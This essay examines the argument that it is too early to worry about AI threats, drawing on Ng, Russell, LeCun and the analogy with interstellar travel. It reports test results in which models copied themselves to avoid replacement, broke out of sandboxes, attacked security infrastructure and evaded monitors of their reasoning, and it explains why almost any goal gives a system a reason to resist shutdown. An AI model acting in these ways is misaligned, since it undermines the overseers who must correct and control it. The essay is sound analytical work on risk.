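# Is it too early to worry about AI threats? The argument from distant human-level AI and interstellar travel

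## What the argument says

The too-early argument is that threats from artificial intelligence (AI) are so far off that it is too early to worry about them or act on them. AI researchers have made this argument for more than a decade, mostly in reply to public figures who warn that AI could one day wipe out humanity. The best-known version comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had worked on AI at Stanford and Google and was at the Chinese search company Baidu by 2015. In an interview that year, which appears in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said that he doesn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said he didn't know whether some AI might turn evil in hundreds of years or thousands, but that it was "just so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

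That remark joins two claims, that dangerous AI may be centuries off and that Ng, at least, does not know what to do about it today. The second does not follow from the first, because how far off a problem is does not determine whether people know what to do about it. A twenty-five-year-old knows what to do now about a retirement forty years away, while nobody knows how to stop an earthquake that may strike a city next week.

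Ng kept using the comparison but changed the distant danger in it. At a conference in March 2016 it was killer robots, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016). In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer on the question site Quora, it was evil superintelligence, and Ng added that we haven't even landed on Mars yet. At Stanford in 2017 it was killer robots again, and Lynch (2017) reports him saying that AI has no clear path to becoming sentient. Ng also switched subjects in the 2015 interview. Asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in forty years, he answered about human-level AI, which he thought would need significantly different algorithms. As evidence, he said that systems trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. The interviewer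 rightly remarked that this did not answer the question. Sentience, human-level ability, superintelligence and malice are different things, and they need not be equally far away.

A looser, popular version of the argument compares sentient AI to travel far beyond Mars, either interstellar (between stars, a few light years or more) or intergalactic (between galaxies, millions of light years). On this view, all of these may happen some day, but no sensible person plans for them. This version has no single author or standard wording.

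Comparisons with space can also be about low probability rather than distance in time. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, a 2026 interview with the writer Yascha Mounk, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, said he would rank extinction by AI "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow" because the probability looks low. He can't be relying on human-level AI being far off, since he has argued at times that something like it may already be here. An argument from low probability needs a different test from an argument from remoteness, and talk of aliens and galaxies makes it easy to switch between them without noticing.

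### The premises

Spelled out, the too-early argument runs like this:

1. AI can threaten humanity only once it is sentient or at human level. (In some versions the threat has to wait for star travel as well.)
2. These things are very far off.
3. Work on so distant a danger achieves little now and can wait until the danger is closer.
4. Attention spent on it comes out of better uses.

So present concern about AI threats is premature.

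All four appear in Ng's early statements. The fourth is clearest in his Quora answer, where he wrote that fears of killer AI were already leading policymakers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom" when they should have been thinking about lost jobs.

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as pain or pleasure. It is distinct from the ability to solve problems. A pocket calculator does arithmetic but, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing. Human-level AI is AI that does nearly all mental work at least as well as skilled people. Companies and researchers often use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for something similar, but their definitions differ so much that a date for AGI means little without knowing which definition is meant. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans in practically every field. Transformative AI is AI capable enough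 to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress, whether or not it matches people at everything. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. Useful timelines give probabilities over years. A forecaster might state a median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, and an 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side. By that standard, "hundreds of years, maybe thousands, I don't know" is barely a timeline, because it specifies neither the level of AI nor the probabilities.

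### Which premises the conclusion needs

Most of the public debate is about premise 2, probably because it sounds like something experts could settle (the AI researcher Oren Etzioni polled colleagues about it in 2016). But premise 2 alone doesn't establish what we should do. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, says that AI's large effects, good or bad, will take decades because so many bottlenecks stand between them and AI's growing capability. He also calls mass unemployment and existential threats valid things to worry about, and says he is glad that people are researching them. His timeline is much shorter than Ng's centuries, and it concerns effects rather than capabilities. Still, he accepts something like premise 2 and rejects the conclusion without contradicting himself.

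Whether a danger counts as "very far off" also depends on the lead time, meaning how long a protection takes to develop and put in place. A danger fifty years away is already too close if the protection takes sixty years, while a danger ten years away can wait a while if the protection takes two.

In the Quora answer, Ng says that everyone in his field hopes for a technological breakthrough and that none of them can predict when one will come. This is plausible, but it weakens his own case for premise 2 because it counts against any confident estimate in centuries. At most, it supports the claim that nobody can see a path from present methods to dangerous AI. That claim is about what researchers know, and no number of years follows from it.

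Without premise 1, the distance of human-level AI would not matter, because less capable systems might do the damage first. The argument depends most on premise 3, which combines two claims, that early work achieves little and that the work can wait. If early work achieves little but the work cannot wait, humanity has a problem that it is bad at solving and cannot put off, which gives little reason to relax. If the work can wait but would do some good now, doing it now is optional.

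Premise 4 is needed to conclude that early work is mistaken rather than merely optional. How much support it needs depends on premise 3. If early work achieves nothing at all, any people or money devoted to it are wasted. If it achieves a little, the person making the argument has to compare it with other uses of the same people and money and show that they would do more good elsewhere.

### How its opponents classify it

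*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) surveys the reasons people give for doubting that AI is dangerous. Its first class of arguments, called "Crux of Time Illusion", includes the claims that AI is not risky now, that the necessary breakthroughs are hundreds or thousands of years off, that there is plenty of time to prepare, and that the future is too uncertain for concern about advanced AI to mean much. The paper attributes the last view to Ng. Other parts of the too-early argument are in different classes. The objection that safety work is futile until there is an advanced AI to study is in a second class, for people who infer from uncertainty that there is no need to worry. Premise 4 has its own class, "Something Else Takes Priority".

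An earlier paper, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), grouped the objections differently. It sorted them into six families and put "Too Far" among those about priorities, next to "Something Else is More Important". It put "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" in a separate family about safety research, and "AI Can't be Conscious" in a technical one. This grouping is better for present purposes because it separates Ng's claim about distance from his claim about usefulness.

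Both works were written by opponents of the views they catalogue. The 2023 survey sorts arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so its categories assume the arguments are wrong. The replies are still worth considering. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that safety mechanisms may take even longer to develop than the AI they are meant for, that much technical work serves both present and future systems, and that it can be possible to prepare for something that is hard to predict. They also quote a reply to the Mars comparison, which is that people already put extensive resources into making AI more capable, while nobody is trying to move billions of humans to Mars. These are real objections to premise 3, and each can be tested.

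Another reply, that preparation should begin immediately because superintelligence has a non-zero chance of arriving early, is too strong. Nearly everything has a non-zero chance of happening, so the decision also has to take into account the size of the chance, the size of the harm and the resources needed to prepare.

### Three things "worry" can mean

People who say it is too early to worry about AI may have any of three activities in mind: monitoring where the technology is going and what could go wrong, funding research into protections, or making binding rules for developers. These activities impose very different burdens, and the argument is much stronger against some than against others.

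The argument is weak as a case against paying attention to AI threats. Under premise 3, we should wait until the danger is closer, but someone has to be watching to know when that is. Ng never really used the argument this way. At the 2016 conference, he said that he did not object to committees studying killer robots but did not want to sit on one himself.

Research is a harder case, and it depends almost entirely on whether early work achieves anything. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who in 2015 accepted raising awareness and scoping out possibilities but compared proposing specific mechanisms to trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of the car. The comparison is fair if the dangerous AI of the future will have little in common with the AI available for study, but it fails to the extent that the two are alike.

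The argument is strongest against binding rules. Rules burden every developer they cover, including those whose systems would never have hurt anyone, and a rule for a machine that nobody can yet describe may well fail to prevent the harm it was written for. The survey includes a version of this argument from aviation, that nobody rushed to write rules for how airplanes should work before working out how to fly. Someone can accept this point completely and still want the research done, and showing that the research is worthwhile doesn't show that it is time for a law. Much of the public disagreement arises because one side says it is too early to regulate and the other takes this to mean that it is too early to think about the problem.

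### What Ng says now

Ng still believes that human-level AI is a long way off. In November 2025 he wrote in his newsletter, The Batch (2025), that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can is "still decades away or longer". According to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, he repeated the estimate to the magazine *Fast Company* in February 2026 and gave learning to drive as an example of such a task. A decade earlier he had spoken of hundreds or thousands of years, but that figure was for AI turning evil and the new one is for AGI, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. His evidence is that, without a lot of customization, he would not trust a current model to prioritize his calendar, screen job applications or choose his lunch.

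Ng also proposes a test for AGI, the "Turing-AGI Test", in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026). The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software and does several days of work designed by a judge. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call center operator, then have it take calls with ongoing feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. The tasks stay secret until the test, so a company cannot tune its model to them. This is a lower bar than Ng's own definition of AGI, because a machine could pass without being able to learn to drive. He doesn't say when he expects a machine to pass. He writes that companies that promise AGI within a few quarters usually do so by lowering the bar much further.

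So Ng still holds a milder form of premise 2, but he now uses it mainly for other purposes, such as reassuring an eighteen-year-old who feared that AI would leave him no meaningful work, or telling executives to discount the hype. When the subject is extinction, he makes different arguments. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he objects that claims about extinction scare young people away from the field. A year later, in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, also published in The Batch, he attributes the warnings to incentives and science fiction. He does say, in the letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them.

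Ng repeated the point in autumn 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Ng told Bloomberg TV that extinction fears were "much more science fiction than science", as NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* reports, and that the new wave of warnings probably served publicity and regulatory aims. He granted that AI brings real risks, including cybersecurity risks. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* also reports his complaint that extinction talk could distract from practical safety work. This complaint repeats premise 4, this time with making AI safe as the better use of attention.

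At a summit in New Delhi in October, he said that the idea of a company wiping out humanity was ridiculous "because technology just doesn't work that way". NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), which reported the remark, also reports his view of the attack that OpenAI's AI agents had made on the code-hosting platform Hugging Face that summer. He said that these were engineering problems, that people would solve them as they had solved the problems of airplanes, by repeatedly finding and fixing faults, and that "we are now in the middle of that process with AI".

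None of these autumn remarks relies on human-level AI being distant. "Technology just doesn't work that way" is a claim about what AI can do in any century, so a person who believes it doesn't need premise 2. Evidence that human-level AI is close would damage the argument Ng made in 2015 but barely affect the one he makes now. His claim about usefulness has also nearly reversed, at least for the AI that exists. In 2015 he did not know how to work productively on AI turning evil, and in 2026 he says there is important engineering work to do to corral AI systems. But fixing today's agents may be a different job from preventing a distant catastrophe, and Ng may only ever have doubted that work on the catastrophe would be useful.

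## Whether a dangerous AI must be sentient or human-level

Discussions of dangerous AI often conflate four properties: sentience, human-level breadth, problem-solving ability, and the pursuit of goals. Problem-solving ability is skill at finding ways to reach some end in a given field. A system pursues a goal, in the sense used here, if it chooses its actions by whether they bring some outcome closer, even if it feels no desire for that outcome.

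Something can have some of these properties without the others. A mouse is very probably sentient and pursues goals, but it could not run a cyberattack. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, picks each move to raise its chance of winning, but it can only play Go, and hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. So premise 1 needs a reason to tie danger to sentience or breadth in particular.

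### Two systems that behave alike

Suppose two AI systems behave identically, but only one has experiences. Given the same inputs, they send the same messages, write the same code and move the same money. If either system broke into a hospital's computers and shut them down, the same patients would die. Any defence that would stop one system would also stop the other, and an investigator with complete logs could not tell which had done it.

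Only the sentient system can suffer, so people could wrong it by how they train it or by switching it off. That is a serious moral question, but the too-early argument is about harm caused by AI. Ng said in 2017 that AI had no clear path to becoming sentient. He may well have been right, but the system without experiences would be just as dangerous.

Perhaps the second system is impossible because nothing could behave that way without experiences. Even so, the behaviour would do the damage, and people could watch for it without first settling on a theory of consciousness.

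Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, makes a more careful version of the objection in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He thinks a machine could care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and can fail, so that it had something to lose. What a chatbot writes has no effect on whether it continues to exist. A machine that really cared would make a poor servant because it would put its own existence ahead of its task, and Di Paolo suggests it might refuse to go to Mars. He may be right about caring, but a machine that only acts as if it cared can do the same harm. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who rejects the idea of an AI survival instinct in the same article, concedes that systems with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects even if they are just role-playing.

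### Capable systems with badly specified goals

The usual reply to premise 1 does not involve consciousness. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave this reply in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a response to an article by Etzioni that mostly disputes survey data. They wrote that the risk need not come from "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". They attributed it to an optimiser, a system that searches for whatever actions score best on an objective. If the optimiser is more intelligent than the people who wrote the objective, its effects are hard to predict and may be impossible to reverse. They credit the mathematician Norbert Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960.

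When people write an objective for an optimiser, they leave out some of what they care about, because nobody can list it all. The optimiser gives no weight to what they left out, so it will sacrifice any amount of that for a slight gain on the objective. Such trades are rare when the optimiser is weak but become common as it gets stronger.

Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), gives the present-day example of social-media algorithms that maximise clicks and, he says, learned to do it by manipulating what users like. The manipulation is hard to establish, but Facebook dropped the objective, which suggests it was a poor one.

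Dafoe and Russell counter only the part of premise 1 about sentience. Their optimiser need not be sentient, but it must be more intelligent than its makers, so a defender of the too-early argument can drop the sentience requirement and still say that the danger is a long way off.

### Why almost any goal favours staying switched on

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off. It predicts the results of its possible actions and takes whichever makes coffee most likely. It also predicts that a person might switch it off on the way, and that it would then fetch nothing. It will therefore act to make a switch-off less likely, unless doing so would hinder the task more than it helps. The same reasoning applies to a machine that pursues stock-market profits or digits of pi, because nearly every goal is harder to reach for a machine that is off. Researchers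 use the term "instrumental convergence" for the way very different final goals favour the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

Russell put the case mathematically, using a robot that fetches coffee, in a 2019 exchange with other AI researchers preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. To give his example some numbers, let the coffee be worth 1 and let the chance that the person switches the robot off be *p*. Leaving the person alone is then worth 1 − *p* on average. The robot can also press a button that disables the person, which makes the coffee certain and so is worth 1. Pressing the button is therefore the best plan whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is only one in a million, and this is true without giving the robot a survival instinct or any hostility to people.

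The objection is that machines will have such drives only if someone builds them in. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people link intelligence to domination because both helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In their view, evolution gave animals a survival instinct, but AI never went through natural selection and serves whatever goals we set. They add that orangutans are highly intelligent and mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker had made much the same point in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something".

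As a claim about intelligence, this is correct, and Russell agrees. He accepts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But he answers that the coffee robot already has a goal, and that this goal, together with the ability to plan, gives it a reason to stay switched on. LeCun and Pinker are arguing against a machine with an inborn lust for power, which Russell's argument does not assume.

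LeCun had a better reply in the 2019 exchange. He said he understood the argument but that it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared the argument to warning that cars without brakes will kill people. In the example, designers would attach a penalty *c* to disabling anyone. Pressing the button would then be worth 1 − *c*, and the robot would press it only if *c* were smaller than *p*. Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate, and that risk would also lower the value of pressing the button. So both sides can accept the mathematics and disagree about whether designers will put a large enough penalty on harming everything that matters.

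Russell thinks companies won't give powerful machines the right objectives, because they already fail to. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years before, and Russell took this as proof that a competent company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun replied that engineers can correct a machine's objective directly, which nobody can do with a person or a corporation. This is an advantage, but a capable enough machine would have the same reason to resist that correction as to resist being switched off, since either would leave its present goal unmet. LeCun also pointed out that a robot sent to fetch coffee has no reason to stay on once it has delivered it. This is true of errands but not of jobs that never finish, such as running a company or guarding a network.

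Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell was not. Alex Turner, reviewing the debate later, thought they should all have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a system learns to seek it. That seems right, because Russell's toy example shows that a system can seek power without any special drive to do so, but not how often real systems will.

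Pinker also objects that stories about misread goals refute themselves, because a machine clever enough to rewire brains would be clever enough to understand what we meant. It probably would, but understanding what people want is different from having that as a goal, and Pinker himself insists that goals are extraneous to intelligence.

### What tests of real systems have found

Popular accounts overstate some of the evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a London audience in 2025 about a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that researchers meant to replace it. Quanta Magazine consulted the transcripts, which come from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. The testers had ordered the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, and had given it a company email that explained both the coming shutdown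 and how it might copy itself. This is poor evidence of a survival instinct. It fits Russell's narrower claim better, since the chatbot's goal was to promote renewable energy and staying in operation served that goal. But after so much prompting, we can learn little from it about what a system would do on its own.

Tests from 2026 are more informative, though they concern boundaries other than the off switch. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of very hard hacking tasks in which a model could attack nearby security infrastructure instead of solving the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of runs, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

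Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, which is a walled-off computing environment. A model could solve most of them only by getting out of the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

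Presumably nobody at either company built in a drive to cross these boundaries, which supports Russell's argument. The sharp falls support LeCun's, because they suggest that engineers can add safeguards once they notice they are missing. But compared with earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

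### Dangerous in one field, weak in others

The rest of premise 1, that AI won't be dangerous until it reaches human level, would be plausible if ability rose evenly across all fields, but it doesn't. Russell notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but this doesn't help them, because humans are ahead in the abilities that decide which species controls the other's future. Pinker describes intelligence as a collection of gadgets for different problems. He uses this to question whether general AI is a coherent idea, but it is also a reason to expect that one gadget may become dangerous while the others are still poor. Ng wouldn't trust a current model to choose his lunch, but that is little evidence about whether the model can hack into a bank.

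Computer security is the clearest example. On 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model qualifies if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad aim. In OpenAI's tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that let a web page opened in a hardened browser run commands on the underlying computer.

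In November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026), OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known kind of weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as past CB-1 but judges it to be below CB-2. Expert testers found that the model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts,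 and made errors that users without expertise did not catch. It also scored 55.8% on a test made from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, while the company would expect 85% from a model that could replace its researchers. Anthropic therefore restricts the model as a possible aid to weapon-makers even though it thinks the model cannot do its researchers' jobs.

The companies made these judgements themselves, under rules they wrote. A developer might overstate a model's abilities, since a frightening model is also an impressive one, or understate them to avoid costly safeguards. Anthropic calls its CB-1 decision conservative, meaning that it applies the safeguards without claiming proof that the model has the ability. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) that Anthropic had also narrowed the CB-2 criterion from significantly helping people to make new weapons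 to replacing world-class specialists, which is harder for a model to do. A "below CB-2" rating is therefore less reassuring than it would have been under the old wording.

People try to misuse these systems. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons (ABC News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI*, 2026).

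### What the sceptic can still say

A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that losing control of a superintelligence is a different danger. A cyberattack or a poison made with AI's help is a serious harm, but people have faced such harms before, and in these cases a human chose to cause them. LeCun and Zador listed weaponisation among the real risks in 2019. If superintelligence is remote, that may still excuse neglecting the danger of losing control of it. LeCun drew this conclusion himself, writing that "we are arguing about the sex of angels" until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for autonomous machines of real intelligence.

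This is a good answer, and it narrows the too-early argument from AI threats in general to loss of control over systems much more capable than today's.

The arrival of human-level AI is a poor estimate of when AI becomes dangerous. If AI's abilities stay uneven, it will reach human level only when some of its weakest skills catch up, and by then its strongest may be far beyond any human's. To escape control, a system would need to be very good at a few things, such as breaking into computers and hiding what it is doing. Some of these skills exist in part. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers tell Astra to try, it can sometimes evade the monitors that read its written reasoning. Anthropic's monitors, however, almost always caught Opus 5.5 doing hidden tasks when they could read its reasoning.

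The danger could also come later than human-level AI. Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that even a superintelligence that designed a better chip would have to get it manufactured, in factories that depend on energy and materials from all over the world. An AI smarter than people may still depend on them as long as they run those factories.

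## What interstellar travel has to do with it

Space travel comes into the debate about AI in several unrelated ways. Ng used Mars to convey how remote the danger is, while popular versions of the argument use interstellar travel. Some of those versions also treat interstellar travel as something AI would need before it could threaten anybody. Others have asked whether humanity could escape from AI to another planet. People who think about interstellar probes have also calculated when it is too soon to launch one, and these calculations are the closest thing to a theory behind the too-early argument.

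### Mars without air

Russell thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe, drink or eat there, because people are already working hard on more capable AI, while nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars.

Russell wrote this in 2019, and "without considering" is now too harsh, since the leading developers test whether their models can hack or help with weapons. The two comparisons also differ in when the trouble starts. Mars could become overpopulated only after generations of successful settlement, and the settlers could watch it happening, whereas a lack of air would kill the first people to arrive. Ng's comparison fits if AI becomes dangerous slowly and long after it becomes capable. Russell's fits if a system could do irreversible harm as soon as it is capable enough. Neither comparison is evidence about which is true.

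Russell also uses interstellar travel to argue for the opposite conclusion. In his book *Human Compatible*, as TIME retells it, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. The aliens may be many light years away, but the time left to prepare depends on when they land, and hardly anyone would think fifty years too early to start. In reply to premise 3, Russell grants that the danger is decades off but denies that this makes concern premature.

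The story also assumes that humanity knows from the email that the aliens exist, that they are coming and roughly when they will arrive. There is no comparable confirmation for superintelligence, so a person who thinks it is centuries away, or will never arrive, can reject the comparison from the start. The aliens will also come whatever people do, while AI will arrive only if people build it, which means humanity could delay it. Many people are instead working to bring it forward, and TIME points out that Russell spent the first half of his career doing so. He told the magazine that humanity "returned to the office" in March 2023, when he and more than 30,000 others signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

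### How far away the stars are

Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres per second, according to Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*. That is about 0.0057% of the speed of light. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri in the Alpha Centauri system, is 4.24 light years away, so a craft at Voyager's speed would need about 75,000 years to get there, the same figure that Brown (2026), in *Alpha Centauri is our closest star system at 4.24 light-years*, gives for today's spacecraft. The Andromeda galaxy, the nearest large galaxy to ours, is about 2.5 million light years away. Dividing distance by speed gives these travel times:

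| Speed | To the nearest star | To the Andromeda galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 (17 km/s) | 75,000 years | 44 billion years |
| 1% of light speed | 424 years | 250 million years |
| 10% of light speed | 42 years | 25 million years |
| 20% of light speed | 21 years | 12.5 million years |

At Voyager's speed, a trip to Andromeda would take about three times the present age of the universe. People who say that AI is as remote as "interstellar or intergalactic travel" are comparing it to two distances that differ by a factor of almost 600,000.

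Travelling fast takes a lot of energy. At speeds well below that of light, a moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass times its speed squared, so one kilogram at a tenth of light speed (30 million metres per second) carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules. For scale, Heller uses the Three Gorges Dam in China, which can produce 22.5 gigawatts. Even if no energy were wasted, the dam would have to run at full power for about five and a half hours to supply that one kilogram. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate in *Eternity in six hours* that a ship with human couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tons. Each thousand tons would take the dam's entire output for more than six hundred years, and the ship would need more energy to slow down at its destination.

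Breakthrough Starshot, the best-known attempt to reach another star, avoids most of this cost by carrying no people. The billionaire Yuri Milner announced it in 2016 and pledged $100 million towards a proof of concept. Lasers on the ground would fire 100 gigawatts at a thin sail for about ten minutes, pushing a craft the weight of a paperclip to a fifth of the speed of light. It would fly past Proxima Centauri about 20 years later.

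Starshot has stalled. Its executive director, Pete Worden, said in an email that the program was on hold and that his group was trying to pass parts of it to others, according to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*. In *Starshot is a success part i*, Benford (2026), who led the sail team for several years, says that Breakthrough paused the project in 2024 but never cancelled it. He says the first phase was only ever meant to look for problems that would rule the idea out, and that it found credible solutions, though these are only concepts that still need experiments. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose plan won Milner over, calculates that Breakthrough spent about $4.5 million, but Benford calls that figure absurd and estimates $25 million. Universe Today's *Laser-Swarm Science at the Proxima Centauri System* describes Starshot as defunct, but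 also reports a 2026 paper that proposes sending a swarm of similar probes.

Lubin thinks a real attempt would take 30 to 50 years of very hard work, the same interval as in Russell's alien email. So anyone who says that dangerous AI is as far off as interstellar travel, and has a tiny unmanned probe in mind, isn't claiming that it is very far off. If launching a probe towards another star is enough to count, interstellar travel may be even closer. Space Daily's *A newly formed nonprofit plans to launch the first spacecraft deliberately targeted* (2026) reports that the nonprofit plans to launch a probe called Fermi Explorer towards Alpha Centauri by 2029 for under $15 million. The probe would take almost 80,000 years to arrive. Depending on what counts as interstellar travel, the comparison could mean three years, half a century or almost 80,000 years.

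### Known obstacles and unknown ones

Engineers can say quite precisely what they still need to build a laser-driven probe. Kelvin Long, a physicist who worked on Starshot, told Scientific American that laser power now costs about $100 per watt and must fall to between one and five cents. That would cut the cost of 100 gigawatts from $10 trillion to between $1 billion and $5 billion. The sail has to be about four metres across, weigh a gram and survive an acceleration 40,000 times that of gravity on Earth. Researchers have assembled the leading candidate material at the scale of millimetres. They have made tens of lasers work together in the laboratory, but the project needs vastly more to work together outdoors.

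No one can make a list like this for human-level AI, because there is no agreed figure for the computing power it needs, and nobody knows whether it needs new ideas or how many. People who say it is as far away as the stars are comparing an unknown distance with one that has been measured.

A sceptic can fairly reply that human-level AI could turn out to be harder than a probe to Proxima Centauri, since the lack of a known obstacle doesn't mean that there isn't one. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so we know that matter can be arranged to think at human level without an enormous supply of energy. We have no comparable example of a thousand-ton ship travelling at a tenth of light speed. For AI, we lack the knowledge of how to do it, which people could acquire suddenly or fail to acquire for centuries.

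Even for space travel, the calculations show what a trip would require but not when it will happen. Heller traced the speed of the fastest vehicles from a steam locomotive in 1804, at about one metre per second, to Voyager 1 in 2015, and found that it had doubled roughly every 15 years. If that trend continued, which he does not claim it will, people would reach 1% of light speed in about 112 years. A forecast of interstellar travel therefore also depends on guesses about investment and invention, but the forecaster at least knows how much faster the ships have to go.

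### An AI on Earth needs no starship

An AI on Earth would not need interstellar travel to be a threat. The people it might harm are here, and so are the computers, power stations, laboratories and factories it might use. The attacks on computer systems described under premise 1 went over ordinary networks. A superintelligence that wanted to take over the planet might need robots or human helpers, but it would have no reason to travel to another star first.

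Some other scenarios do require interstellar travel. In one, machines built by aliens arrive here. The aliens would need the starships, so human progress in rocketry doesn't affect the danger. In another, an AI built on Earth spreads through the galaxy or beyond, which would affect anyone living there and what humanity could later do with those places.

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how a civilisation could spread between galaxies. In their plan, the civilisation first takes Mercury apart to build mirrors around the sun. The first square kilometre of solar panels powers the mining that produces more collectors, which power more mining, so the whole planet is used up in about 31 years. Large electromagnetic guns or lasers then launch probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself from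 an asteroid, plus a rocket to slow it down. With fusion rockets, the probes weigh 15 tonnes and travel at 80% of light speed. Two go to each of about 760 million galaxies, and launching them all takes as much energy as the sun puts out in about six hours.

If the machine has to weigh 500 tons, the paper's upper limit, the six hours become 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg also admit that small changes in their assumptions about dust between galaxies or the efficiency of the rockets would greatly increase the energy needed. So the design is better evidence that known physics allows intergalactic travel than that anyone will do it.

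In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, AI comes before intergalactic travel, which matters for the too-early argument. They assume that people could plausibly have AI and self-copying machines within the next few millennia, and they use both to reach other galaxies. The replicator needs an AI to run it after a journey of millions of years, when nobody is around to give instructions. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right, a person who puts off worrying about AI until intergalactic travel is near will start worrying after AI has arrived, and long after it was settled on Earth whether people could keep control of it.

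There is a better case for not worrying about machines sent by aliens. By the same calculation, probes that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than 2.5 million galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg take our survival as evidence against machines that wipe out young civilisations, because stationing such machines everywhere would take few resources. That evidence is weakened by the fact that if the machines had come, nobody would be here to discuss it. But there is no sign of them and no obvious way to prepare, and these are much better reasons not to worry than distance.

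### Mars as a refuge

If AI became dangerous on Earth, people on another planet might survive. Musk, whose company SpaceX wants to settle Mars, has cast doubt on this. He warned in a television interview that running to Mars would be no use because the robots would get us there too (Newman, 2014, *Elon Musk*).

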